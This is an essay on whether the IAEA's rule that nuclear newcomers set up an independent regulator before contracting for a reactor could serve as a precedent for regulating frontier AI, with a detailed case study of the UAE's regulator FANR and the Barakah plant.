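# The regulator-before-reactor rule for new nuclear states as a precedent for AI

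## Nuclear newcomers, their regulators and states that build AI

A nuclear newcomer is a country that is preparing, building or starting its first nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls these "embarking countries" and asks them to take their steps in a certain order, which includes setting up an independent and competent nuclear regulator before they contract for, build or run a reactor. This part of the order is the regulator-before-reactor rule. States that build advanced artificial intelligence have no comparable order to follow. Some train large AI models themselves or pay others to do so, and some leave the work to private companies. Should these states also have a capable, independent regulator before they build frontier AI?

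### Who does what in a first nuclear programme

The regulator is the state body that sets safety requirements, grants or refuses licences, inspects the plant and enforces the rules. The operator is the organisation that owns or runs the plant and holds its licences. A promoter is any ministry, agency or company whose task is to get the technology built and used, such as an energy ministry that has promised the public new electricity by a certain year. In the United Arab Emirates, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) licenses the Barakah plant, and a separate company runs it.

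The IAEA's *Milestones Approach*, its guidance for newcomers, gives the government overall responsibility for safety and calls for a competent and independent regulator. Independence means that no promoter of nuclear power can overrule the regulator on safety. Competence means that the regulator's staff, with whatever outside experts they hire, can judge the operator's evidence for themselves. A country can pass a nuclear law and open a regulator's office without achieving either.

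Regulators use gates, which are steps that nobody may take until a stated condition is met. For example, an operator may load fuel only once it holds an operating licence. The regulator-before-reactor rule is a sequencing rule that applies to the licensing body itself, which must exist and be capable before the project reaches a given step. The IAEA estimates that a country takes about 10 to 15 years to go from first considering nuclear power to having a working plant. It divides that time into three phases, each ending in a test of readiness, and places the creation of the regulatory framework in the phase before the country invites bids for a reactor.

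### What the IAEA can and cannot compel

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a 1953 proposal by US President Dwight Eisenhower. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes the proposal as an effort to share civilian nuclear technology and stop weapons from spreading, but also as an attempt to make nuclear development legitimate in spite of its risks. Under its founding treaty, the Statute, the IAEA still aims to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity and, so far as it is able, to keep its own assistance out of military use. Promoting nuclear energy is therefore part of the IAEA's own work, although it asks newcomers to keep regulator and promoter apart.

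The IAEA has little power to impose safety rules. It may write safety standards and apply them to its own operations and to projects that use materials, equipment or services it has supplied. It can apply them elsewhere only if a state asks. An IAEA fact sheet describes the standards as "not legally binding on Member States", which may adopt them at their own discretion. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts more than 200 of them in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* and notes that countries use them in different ways. ONR used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own safety principles.

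The exception is operations that the IAEA assists, where its safety standards do bind the state, according to the *IAEA Safety Standards overview* (2024), a set of lecture slides. Before approving such a project, the agency's Board of Governors must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate, and inspectors may later check that the state follows them. A newcomer that buys its plant from a foreign vendor is not covered unless it invites the agency in.

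The IAEA's role with most newcomers is advisory. Its peer review, the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, looks for gaps in a country's preparations, and the agency then draws up a work plan and returns to track progress. Its guidance is not legally binding, even on a government that signs a reactor contract before closing those gaps. The 1994 *Convention on Nuclear Safety* does oblige its parties to have a regulatory body, though they police it themselves by reviewing one another's reports. The convention could enter into force only after 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with a reactor that had already run, so it began as a treaty among countries that mostly had nuclear plants.

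### Safety and safeguards

The IAEA deals with both safety, which means preventing accidents, and safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The two words are easy to confuse in English, but they involve different inspectors, and a plant that accounts for all its uranium could still be unsafe. A safeguards inspector counts fuel, examines seals and cameras, and compares the results with what the state has declared. A safety inspector checks whether the reactor core would stay cool if the power failed and whether the staff have practised for a power failure.

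The legal basis differs as well. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2024) describes the safeguards system as the means of verifying such commitments. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) puts the work at roughly 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs the UN Security Council. If the state does not act, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back.

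A state that lets its nuclear regulator weaken faces nothing of that kind, unless its plant is an IAEA project. The people who can shut down an unsafe reactor work for the host state. This is why the IAEA writes its safety standards mainly for national regulators, and why it matters so much whether a newcomer has a good one.

Most calls for an "IAEA for AI" draw on the agency's safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the comparison famous in May 2023, when he cited the creation of the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating a technology, as Röhrlich recounts. He repeated the call at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as Kalak (2026) reported in *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*. Researchers have mostly taken the same approach. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether each of 24 tools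 used by the IAEA's Department of Safeguards could help to verify what states do with AI. The Alva Myrdal Centre compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties with a future AI treaty in mind. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, called on states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons in a September 2026 interview, published in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

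Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some call AI governance, because nobody could lump together what happens in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage it. He did want some common criteria, and work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. The article's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), overstates his position as opposition to global control of AI.

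Critics of the nuclear model object that inspectors can detect traces of fissile material but cannot track software in the same way (see, for example, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, 2023). This is a strong objection to safeguards for AI but a weaker one to a rule about domestic regulators, because a regulator deals with organisations on its own territory and can be given legal power to demand access to them.

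One recent proposal does lean towards the safety side. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework should help each country build its own means of assessing and managing the risks. Gill also said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six. Helping states build their own capacity is close to what the IAEA does with nuclear newcomers. But Guterres' deadline is for developing the framework, whereas a newcomer has to build its capacity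 before it has a reactor.

### Frontier AI, national programmes and testing bodies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) takes a different definition, based on danger, from Anderljung and colleagues. It covers highly capable foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. The two definitions largely agree on the newest models but may differ on older ones, because a model does not become harmless when a better one appears.

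A national model programme is a state's own or state-backed effort to train large AI models. In nuclear terms, the state is a promoter, and it is also the operator if a public body does the training. Where private companies train the models with their own money, they are the operators, but the state may still be a promoter through its industrial policy.

An AI testing body is a government body that evaluates AI models, such as an AI safety or security institute. Britain and the United States have both opened one. A testing body may be very good at examining models for dangerous abilities but have no legal power to stop a developer from releasing one, so a state can have a promoter, several operators and a respected testing body but no regulator. Some testing bodies do have legal powers, so a body's name doesn't show whether it has any. The campaign group ControlAI wants states to turn these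 institutes into independent national regulators that license frontier developers and enforce safety standards, which implies that they are not regulators now.

A state that builds AI can also acquire its regulator last. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said that the U.S. industry and administration might soon agree on a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. By then American companies had been selling frontier models for years.

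Asking for the regulator first is therefore a stronger demand than asking for regulation, and many people who want rules for AI would accept rules that follow the technology. The argument for the nuclear order is that a late regulator has to judge a project after the state has spent the money and made its promises, when refusing is hardest. Critics can reply that officials learn a technology by dealing with it, and that a state which waits for its regulator may fall behind its rivals. These arguments apply to reactors too, so the newcomers' experience is evidence of how they play out there, though not necessarily of how they would for AI.

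### How scholars have used nuclear precedents

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI governance. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English texts, and left out those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. She sorted the remaining works into four problem areas.

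Some scholars study the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control after the Second World War. Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Others write about international security. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. A third group writes about international institutions and agreements. Its work includes the proposal for an IAEA for AI and most of the doubts about it, which concern the agency's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of agreement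 on how dangerous AI is.

The regulator-before-reactor rule would fit in the remaining area, domestic safety regulation. Hatz calls this a "relatively new category" and suggests that the EU's AI Act and the national AI safety institutes may have created the demand for it. Researchers in this area look at nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance. They study the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints, and several recommend a single outside oversight body with a clear mandate. Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. Other work covers who should pay for a catastrophe and how to report accidents and near misses. Hatz finds these researchers rather optimistic. The agencies they use as blueprints are old and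 well staffed, whereas a newcomer's problem is how to set up its first such agency while a promoter waits to start building.

Hatz mainly finds that the analogy can be useful even though AI and nuclear technology differ a great deal, because scholars use it in three ways that do not require close similarity. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability. They draw warnings from cases such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They also cite the boldness of such early plans to win a hearing for bold proposals now. Hatz accepts that copying a policy from one field to the other would require close similarity. Holding states that build AI to the newcomers' order of steps would be copying a policy, so it depends on a closer similarity than most of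 the 43 works require. A single mismatch, such as the lack of any AI equivalent to loading fuel, could undermine it.

Nuclear newcomers offer more cases to compare than early nuclear history, which Hatz, repeating a caution from Zaidi and Dafoe, describes as a sample of one. Several countries have started nuclear power programmes in recent decades, and they have followed the IAEA's regulator-before-reactor sequence with varying care. There are still few of them, though, and no one can rerun a country's programme with its regulator set up at a different stage.

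None of the works that Hatz describes takes up the newcomer rule, and no later publication appears to apply it to AI, though some come close. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, with approvals before a model goes ahead, and that an international agency harmonise and monitor their regulation. These approvals apply to models, whereas the newcomer rule would apply to the state's own readiness to issue them. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore suggested in 2023 that the IAEA's methods of building nuclear safety skills, through training, staff development and managing and sharing knowledge, could carry over to AI, but as a way to narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries. An article in The National Interest (2025) drew lessons for AI from the US Atomic Energy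 Act of 1954, which opened nuclear technology to private business and put that business under a federal regulator in the same law. That is close to the order newcomers follow, although the United States was not new to nuclear technology by 1954. Hatz also co-wrote *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series on the blog The Next Frontier.

The comparison has to draw on two literatures that barely overlap, one on countries that built a first reactor and the other on how states license, test and oversee AI.

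## What the IAEA asks a new nuclear state to do, and in what order

Newcomers follow the order of steps in the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024). The agency first published this guidance in 2007 and revised it in 2015, after the Fukushima accident and the agency's first review missions. Since then, two countries that used it to prepare have started running their first reactors.

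The IAEA distinguishes a nuclear power programme from a nuclear power project. A project is the finite job of building a plant. A programme covers one or more plants and everything needed to support them for about a century, from construction to waste disposal. The three phases and their milestones apply to the programme. A country reaches Milestone 1 when it is "ready to make a knowledgeable commitment" to nuclear power, Milestone 2 when it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract for its first plant, and Milestone 3 when it is ready to operate that plant. The milestones have no set dates, and a country reaches each one by finishing the work of that phase.

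The IAEA groups the work into 19 "infrastructure issues": national position, nuclear safety, management, funding and financing, legal framework, safeguards, regulatory framework, radiation protection, electrical grid, human resource development, stakeholder engagement, site and supporting facilities, environmental protection, emergency preparedness and response, nuclear security, nuclear fuel cycle, radioactive waste management, industrial involvement and procurement. They are not listed in order of importance. The regulator has its own issue but also has duties under many of the others, such as safeguards, security and emergency preparedness. It is much less involved in a few, such as electrical grid, which requires a country to study whether its network could cope if a reactor supplying more than 10% of its capacity suddenly stopped.

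The IAEA's timeline is "at least" 10 to 15 years. A companion safety guide, *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (SSG-16, 2020), treats that range as what a country needs "under optimum conditions". The guide gives average lengths of one to three years for Phase 1, three to seven for Phase 2 and seven to ten for Phase 3, or 11 to 20 years in total. On these averages, a new regulator has three to seven years to become able to judge a reactor.

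### What the regulator does in each phase

In Phase 1 the country works out whether it wants nuclear power. The IAEA suggests that the government set up a coordinating body, called a nuclear energy programme implementing organisation (NEPIO), that reports to a senior minister or the head of government. The NEPIO studies all 19 issues and writes a report for the people who will decide. The report has to acknowledge that a large release of radioactive material remains possible and that the country would have to manage the consequences. It also has to include plans for an independent regulator, covering its legal powers, funding and the outside help it is likely to need.

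The IAEA wrote SSG-16 for a state that has neither a nuclear regulator nor an operator when Phase 1 begins. Newcomers usually already have an authority that licenses radiation sources in hospitals and industry, and the IAEA wants that authority represented in the NEPIO from the start. A government may expand it into the nuclear regulator, which can save scarce staff, although the IAEA warns that nuclear power is significantly more complex to regulate than radiation sources. The NEPIO should also identify the regulator's future senior managers before Phase 1 ends, because the regulator has to open early in Phase 2.

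Phase 2 starts with the government's formal decision to go ahead. The legislature passes a nuclear law covering safety, security, safeguards and liability for accidents, and the regulator begins to hire and train staff, make agreements with experienced regulators abroad and write regulations. The IAEA asks the regulator to start with the regulations that could affect the choice of reactor, and to define its site requirements early so that the operator can use them to choose a site.

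By the end of Phase 2, the regulator should have enough competent staff and money to license a site, review and license a plant design, oversee construction and enforce the rules. Its regulations on siting, design, construction, manufacturing and safety management should be ready for the operator to use in its bid documents or contract talks. The IAEA accepts that the regulator may still need substantial help from consultants and technical support organisations, expert bodies that do safety analysis for regulators.

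Phase 3 begins with the call for bids, or with contract talks if the country has already chosen a supplier. The operator prepares a preliminary safety analysis report arguing that the design will be safe on the chosen site. The regulator reviews the report independently and decides whether to grant a construction licence. Its inspectors then check the work of the operator and its suppliers while other staff write the rules for the next stage. The IAEA describes this as delivering the functions needed at each step while managing growth.

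The plant's systems are tested during construction, first one by one and then in plant-wide tests before any fuel is loaded. The operator then loads the fuel, starts the first chain reaction and raises the power in steps. Many of the IAEA's conditions must be met before the fuel arrives, because the site becomes a nuclear site that day. By then, the operator needs radiation monitoring, qualified protection officers and accident insurance, and the government, the operator and the regulator must have completed and tested their emergency arrangements. A full simulator of the control room should be running at least 18 months before fuel loading so the operating staff can train on it.

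### The order as a set of gates

The table lists five gates drawn from the Milestones guidance. Commitment, contract and operation correspond to its three milestones, and construction and fuel loading are steps within Phase 3.

| Gate | When | What the regulator must have or be able to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the government decides to start a programme | End of Phase 1 | Nothing yet as a nuclear regulator, but there are plans for its powers, staff and funding, and the NEPIO has identified its likely senior managers |
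| Contract: the operator invites bids or negotiates with a supplier | End of Phase 2 | A legal basis in force, regulations ready for the bid documents, and staff able to license a site, assess a design and inspect construction |
| Construction: the operator starts to build | Early to middle Phase 3 | All construction regulations, guides and standards in place, and a finished review of the preliminary safety analysis report |
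| Fuel loading: the operator puts fuel into the reactor | Late Phase 3 | Rules for commissioning, staff and equipment for its own emergency role, and completed checks of the operator's radiation protection and emergency plans |
| Operation: the operator runs the plant | End of Phase 3 | A full inspection programme, staff to carry it out, and proof that the operator meets the rules on training and certification |

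The IAEA's order is much stricter than a rule that only required a regulator before operation. Under that rule, a country could sign a contract, start building the plant and wait until the last few years to hire its inspectors. Going by the average durations in SSG-16, the contract gate comes seven to ten years before the plant is ready to run.

The contract settles much of what the regulator will later have to judge. If the regulator's design rules exist when the operator asks for bids, suppliers can include the cost of meeting them in their prices. If the rules come later, the operator may have to renegotiate the design, or the regulator may come under pressure to accept what the state has bought. The IAEA similarly warns that a country that has not passed the relevant laws before inviting bids runs a much higher risk of costly delays.

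Preparing in this order costs little compared with the reactor. The IAEA cites estimates that all the preparatory work, excluding hardware such as grid upgrades, costs 5 to 10% of the contract price for two large reactors, and that about 15% of this is spent in Phase 2. Phase 2 therefore costs roughly 0.75 to 1.5% of the contract price, and the regulator accounts for only part of that. The larger burden is the three to seven years that Phase 2 takes, during which the promoter has no plant to show.

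The IAEA asks a new nuclear state to have a regulator that can license and oversee construction before it signs a contract for its first plant. The inspection programme for a running plant can wait, and so can many of the regulations on waste and spent fuel. The regulator only has to be ready for the next thing it will need to judge. This makes the rule less demanding than its name suggests and probably more practical, because few countries could keep a full staff of operations inspectors busy for ten years without a plant.

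The order is weaker when the government picks its supplier early. The first edition of the Milestones guidance focused on competitive bidding. The 2015 revision also covered countries that deal with a single supplier, often through an agreement between governments. In SSG-16 the IAEA accepts that a state with an early partner may select its technology in Phase 1, when it may not yet have a regulator. Contract talks should still wait for Milestone 2, but by then the regulator may be writing rules for a reactor its government has already chosen. The IAEA notes that newcomers in this position have developed regulations in line with those of the supplier's country. This saves time and gives the new regulator well-tested rules, but it leaves the regulator little room to prefer a different design.

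The government also judges its own readiness at the first two gates, commitment and contract. At construction, fuel loading and operation, the regulator can refuse permission and the operator has to stop. A regulator that knows it is unprepared cannot block the contract by refusing a licence, because the contract doesn't need one, but it may be able to withhold site approval where national law provides for that.

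### How binding the order is

The Milestones guidance has the least legal weight of the IAEA texts on new nuclear states. The agency publishes it in the Nuclear Energy Series as part of its statutory task of spreading information on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the officers responsible for the 2024 edition work in its Division of Nuclear Power. Member states could comment on the text before publication, but the IAEA notes that the recommendations "represent expert opinion" and do not rest on a consensus of all its members.

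SSG-16 has higher status because it belongs to the IAEA safety standards, which reflect an international consensus. It contains 197 actions for the first three phases, each worded as what a state or organisation "should" do. The IAEA explains that the actions are recommendations on when to apply requirements that already exist elsewhere in the standards, not new requirements. For each set of requirements, the guide marks the phases in which people in the country should know about it, begin to apply it and apply it in full. The IAEA also allows "some flexibility" to suit national circumstances.

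The IAEA's main requirements for regulators are in *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1), which covers everything from a single radiation source to a nuclear power programme. A government must adopt a national policy and strategy for safety, create a legal framework, and establish a regulator that has the authority, competence and resources to do its work and makes safety decisions independently. Although the wording is mandatory, these requirements, like the IAEA's other safety standards, bind a state only in projects that the IAEA assists. The timetable for a new nuclear state is in a separate document, SSG-16.

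The Convention on Nuclear Safety does bind the states that join it. It entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to the IAEA. Under Article 7, each party has to maintain a legal framework with four parts:

- national safety requirements;
- a licensing system that prohibits anyone from operating a nuclear installation without a licence;
- inspection and assessment of installations;
- enforcement, including the power to suspend, change or revoke a licence.

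Article 8 of the treaty requires each party to "establish or designate a regulatory body" to carry out that framework, and to give that body "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Each party must also keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Other articles require each party to take the necessary steps in national law and to report on them before each review meeting.

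Neither article contains the newcomers' timetable. The treaty defines a regulatory body as one with legal authority to grant licences and to regulate siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation or decommissioning, so a party that left construction unsupervised would find that hard to defend at a review meeting. But Article 7's only explicit rule about sequence is that nobody may operate a plant without a licence. A party could sign a reactor contract in the year it founded its regulator without clearly breaking either article. A state that has not joined has no duties under the treaty, so the IAEA advises newcomers to plan their membership in Phase 1 and take the steps to join in Phase 2.

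The binding rule is therefore close to "no operation without a licence", and the stricter rule about the contract comes only from guidance. Someone who wants an AI regulator to exist before a state buys or builds a large training system can cite the IAEA's advice and the practice of countries that followed it, but not a treaty obligation.

### How the IAEA checks a country's progress

The IAEA carries out its main check on newcomers, the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, only when a country's government asks for it. The country first assesses itself on all 19 issues against the conditions the IAEA publishes for each phase. A team of IAEA staff and outside experts then visits, compares the self-assessment with documents and interviews, and lists the gaps. Between the 2015 and 2024 editions of the Milestones guidance, the agency carried out 19 of these missions, including the first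 two for countries at the end of Phase 3.

The reviewers check whether the law gives the regulator the right powers, whether it has staff and money for the phase ahead, and whether its regulations are on schedule. Their review also covers subjects ranging from waste disposal to bank loans, so it can devote only part of its time to the regulator. The IAEA has a more specialised peer review, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, which compares a country's regulatory system with the safety standards. According to SSG-16, this review is also done at the state's request.

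The IAEA's reviewers cannot suspend a country's nuclear programme, so a bad finding leads only to a work plan and follow-up reviews. A government that expects an unfavourable review can also put off asking for one. This is a serious limit, because the countries that most need an outside review may have the strongest reasons to delay it.

A poor review can still make it harder for a country to attract lenders and reactor suppliers, who want to know whether it can manage a plant. The IAEA lists "a competent, effectively independent regulatory body with secure continuous funding" among the things that make a newcomer attractive to them. It also suggests that suppliers use the Milestones guidance to assess a buyer's progress. Suppliers may not always act on what they learn, since they also want to sell reactors.

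### Late regulators and small reactors

The IAEA admits that countries have not always kept to its order, writing in the 2024 guidance that the development of the regulator "in some countries has lagged" behind the programme as a whole. It does not name the countries, say how many there were or describe what happened to their projects. As a remedy, it asks the NEPIO to give the regulator high priority. But the NEPIO's listed tasks also include "maintaining momentum", so the same body has to protect the regulator's schedule and keep the project moving. The guidance has no rule for which should give way if the two conflict.

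The IAEA expects small modular reactors to make the problem harder. These reactors have a lower output than conventional ones, and manufacturers plan to build them largely in factories and install them one module at a time. An annex added in 2024 covers the designs that the IAEA thought newcomers might be able to buy by 2030, which mostly use familiar water-cooled or gas-cooled technology. After several meetings, the agency concluded that the Milestones approach still applies to small modular reactors, including the requirement for a competent regulator.

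A smaller reactor may reduce some of the preparation. It contains less radioactive material, so the emergency zone around it could be smaller. It also puts less strain on a small grid, needs less money at the start and may need fewer people to run it. However, the IAEA expects the range of skills to stay the same and thinks the number of staff in the regulator and the NEPIO will probably not fall, because somebody still has to assess the design, license the site and inspect the work.

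The IAEA expects small reactors to take less than the usual 10 to 15 years, although it says there are no data yet to confirm this. It has kept the same order of steps and asks newcomers to build up their regulators faster to match. This is the part of the nuclear guidance most relevant to AI, because AI changes so quickly. But the IAEA offers little evidence that a regulator can learn the same skills in less time, and its own remark about lagging regulators is a reason for doubt.

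In some countries, private investors in small reactors have started the discussions about nuclear power before the government did. The annex still requires the government to lead the national strategy, but a promoter with money and a finished design may be much further along than a state that has not yet set up a regulator.

Help for new regulators is also less certain with these designs. The IAEA recommends that a newcomer's regulator draw on the experience of a country that has licensed a similar reactor, and it expects mutual recognition of licensing decisions to remain useful. Both require an experienced regulator to have licensed a similar design first. Some in the industry would like common international rules, so that one approval could serve in many countries, but the IAEA notes that people have promoted this idea for large reactors for many years and that it will take time. The agency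 was still evaluating whether its safety standards were adequate for small reactors when it published the annex.

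## The United Arab Emirates: the regulator and the Barakah plant

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is one of two countries that have started a first reactor after preparing with the Milestones guidance. Its Barakah plant, on the Gulf coast west of Abu Dhabi city, has four reactors of a South Korean design and supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE was the first newcomer in 27 years to build a nuclear plant, according to the IAEA's *United Arab Emirates*, a country profile coordinated by the Emirati ambassador to the agency. The UAE formally followed the IAEA's sequence, but it founded its regulator, FANR, only three months before it ordered the reactors, and FANR grew mostly afterwards.

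### From the 2008 policy to the reactor contract

Emirati officials began work on a nuclear policy in 2006. They expected the country to need more than 40 gigawatts of electricity capacity by 2020, up from 15.5 in 2008. The government published the policy in April 2008, describing nuclear power as one of several options. It promised to follow IAEA standards and to set up an independent regulator. It also renounced enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which made possible a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

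The government next sent a draft nuclear law to the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States for comment, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), a report by 13 senior regulatory experts from 12 countries. Companies from three of those four countries were competing to build the plant. The president issued the law on 23 September 2009, and it took effect the next day, which the IAEA profile gives as FANR's founding date. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*, an industry overview updated in July 2026, dates the law to October, but the IAEA documents and FANR's staff date it to September.

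By then the UAE had invited nine companies to express interest, cut the list to three groups, led by France's Areva, GE Hitachi and the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), and asked for bids by the middle of 2009. On 23 December the ruler of Abu Dhabi formally established the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), which would own the plant. Four days later, ENEC announced that it had chosen KEPCO's consortium for a contract worth about $20.4 billion.

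Viktorsson's *Establishing a Regulatory Process, Participants and Rules* (2012), a set of slides by FANR's deputy director general for operations, describes the award as the result of a year-long evaluation of bids, so the evaluation must have started about nine months before FANR existed. Viktorsson lists safety first among the criteria, ahead of price, but FANR had at most three months to influence how the evaluators judged safety.

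The table counts the months from 24 September 2009 to each later step.

| Step | Date | Months after FANR's founding |
|---|---|---|
| ENEC chooses the Korean consortium | 27 December 2009 | 3 |
| FANR licenses the selection of a site | 28 February 2010 | 5 |
| FANR licenses site preparation and the manufacture of major components | 8 July 2010 | 9 |
| FANR licenses construction of Units 1 and 2 | 17 July 2012 | 34 |
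| FANR licenses construction of Units 3 and 4 | 15 September 2014 | 60 |
| FANR licenses operation of Unit 1 | 16 February 2020 | 125 |
| Unit 1 enters commercial operation | April 2021 | 138 |

The programme took 13 years from the 2008 policy to commercial operation, within the IAEA's range of 10 to 15. The early part was unusually short. SSG-16 gives three to seven years for Phase 2 alone, whereas the UAE went from its policy to a contract with a supplier in 20 months.

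### What "regulator first" meant in practice

By December 2009, the UAE had met the IAEA's contract gate in law, with a nuclear statute and a regulator, FANR, that had sole authority to grant, suspend and revoke licences. It had not met the gate's condition on regulations, because FANR did not exist when bids were invited and so could not have given bidders its design rules. In fairness, SSG-16 did not exist then either. The IAEA was still preparing it for publication in December 2011, and the review team worked from an approved draft.

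FANR wrote its rules after ENEC had picked the reactor. The rules draw heavily on IAEA guidance and on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Korean design is based on an American one, and Korean and American rules are similar, which the IAEA team thought had "greatly facilitated" FANR's work. Drawing on the American rules also meant that FANR was writing rules to suit a reactor the state had already bought. For some early steps, FANR had no regulation. When ENEC wanted to prepare the site and manufacture components, FANR told it by letter what to submit.

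The manufacturing licence limited what FANR could later refuse. Reactor vessels and steam generators take years to make, so ENEC asked for permission to order them early. FANR granted a "limited construction licence" in July 2010, two years before it finished reviewing the plant's design. The licence covered 13 items at first and 15 later, including the reactor vessels, the main coolant pumps and the steel lining of the containment. FANR attached conditions, such as access to the factories and notice of design changes, but by December 2011 manufacturers had begun work on some of the parts. A refusal in 2012 would have left the state with very expensive equipment and no plant to install it in.

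The IAEA's outside check also came late. Its infrastructure mission, which assessed the UAE's work for Phase 2, took place from 16 to 23 January 2011, almost 13 months after the contract award (IAEA, 2011).

The UAE required a licence from its regulator, FANR, before each physical step. ENEC needed one to choose and prepare the site, to have a reactor vessel made and to pour concrete. Those licences support using the UAE as a precedent for an AI regulator, but FANR probably came too late to have much effect on what ENEC bought.

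### Hiring a regulator from abroad

A board of management runs FANR and makes the final decision on every licence. The cabinet appoints the board's members, who must be Emirati citizens, for three-year terms. The board appoints a director general, who in 2011 was William Travers. The World Nuclear Association writes that "a senior US regulator" headed the first board, but the citizenship rule makes that impossible, so the description probably refers to the director general.

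FANR had 128 staff in September 2011, two years after its founding, 153 at the end of 2012 and about 251 in January 2022. The share of Emiratis rose from 54% in 2012 to 72% in 2022. According to Viktorsson, Emiratis held 72% of the administrative jobs in 2012 but only 42% of those in the operations division, which does the licensing and inspection. The foreign staff came from 23 countries. About two fifths of them were American, Canadian or British, and only about 3% were Korean, so FANR did not recruit mainly from the reactor supplier's country.

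This approach gave FANR experienced people quickly. The IAEA team found that senior staff generally came from countries with mature regulators and trained young Emiratis on the job. The team judged staffing adequate for FANR's tasks at the time, counting outside contractors. It also noted a significant number of vacancies, warned FANR against depending on a few key individuals, and called the high proportion of foreigners a vulnerability. FANR's nuclear safety department had 27 people and planned to reach 48 by the end of 2013.

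FANR also had to license every hospital, clinic and company that used radiation sources. It had taken over the work of five older radiation regulators, whose overlapping roles an IAEA mission had criticised in 2006. By December 2011, FANR had received 580 applications, issued 413 licences and carried out about 150 inspections. The review team expected about 95% of the public's man-made radiation exposure in the UAE to come from medicine. The team found that FANR had recently approved a linear accelerator, a machine used to treat cancer, before anyone had inspected the installation, and said that this "was not good practice". It reminded FANR not to let the push for nuclear power fragment its approach to safety.

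### The construction review

ENEC applied to build Units 1 and 2 on 27 December 2010, exactly a year after it chose the supplier. The application was about 9,000 pages long. FANR divided the review into seven technical packages, plus one to bring the results together. A FANR employee led each technical package, with a counterpart from the contractors.

FANR hired three consortia, whose members included the Finnish research centre VTT and the French and German technical support organisations IRSN and GRS. The contractors drafted the safety evaluation, which had about 200 sections. FANR's staff reviewed the drafts and took responsibility for the final text, and the board approved it. FANR also wrote 21 review instructions based on the NRC's review plan. Reviewers had to follow FANR's own requirements wherever these differed from the NRC's plan.

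Sources disagree on how much work the review took. The IAEA team counted about 18 person-years of contractors' work and put this at half the total, which implies about 36 person-years. Viktorsson reports more than 200 FANR staff and international experts, and more than 150 person-years. The IAEA profile lists over 60 FANR staff. Sixty people working full time for 18 months would make 90 person-years, so Viktorsson's total requires either much more contractor work than the IAEA team counted or a broader definition of the review.

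Korea's regulator, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), had already evaluated Shin Kori 3 and 4, the reference plant for Barakah. FANR used that evaluation so that it could concentrate on what was specific to the UAE. The Gulf at Barakah is about 35°C, against about 27°C for the sea at Shin Kori, so Barakah needed larger heat exchangers and condensers. Its generators also had to supply a 50-hertz grid instead of a 60-hertz one. KINS inspectors helped FANR inspect a Korean factory that was making the components.

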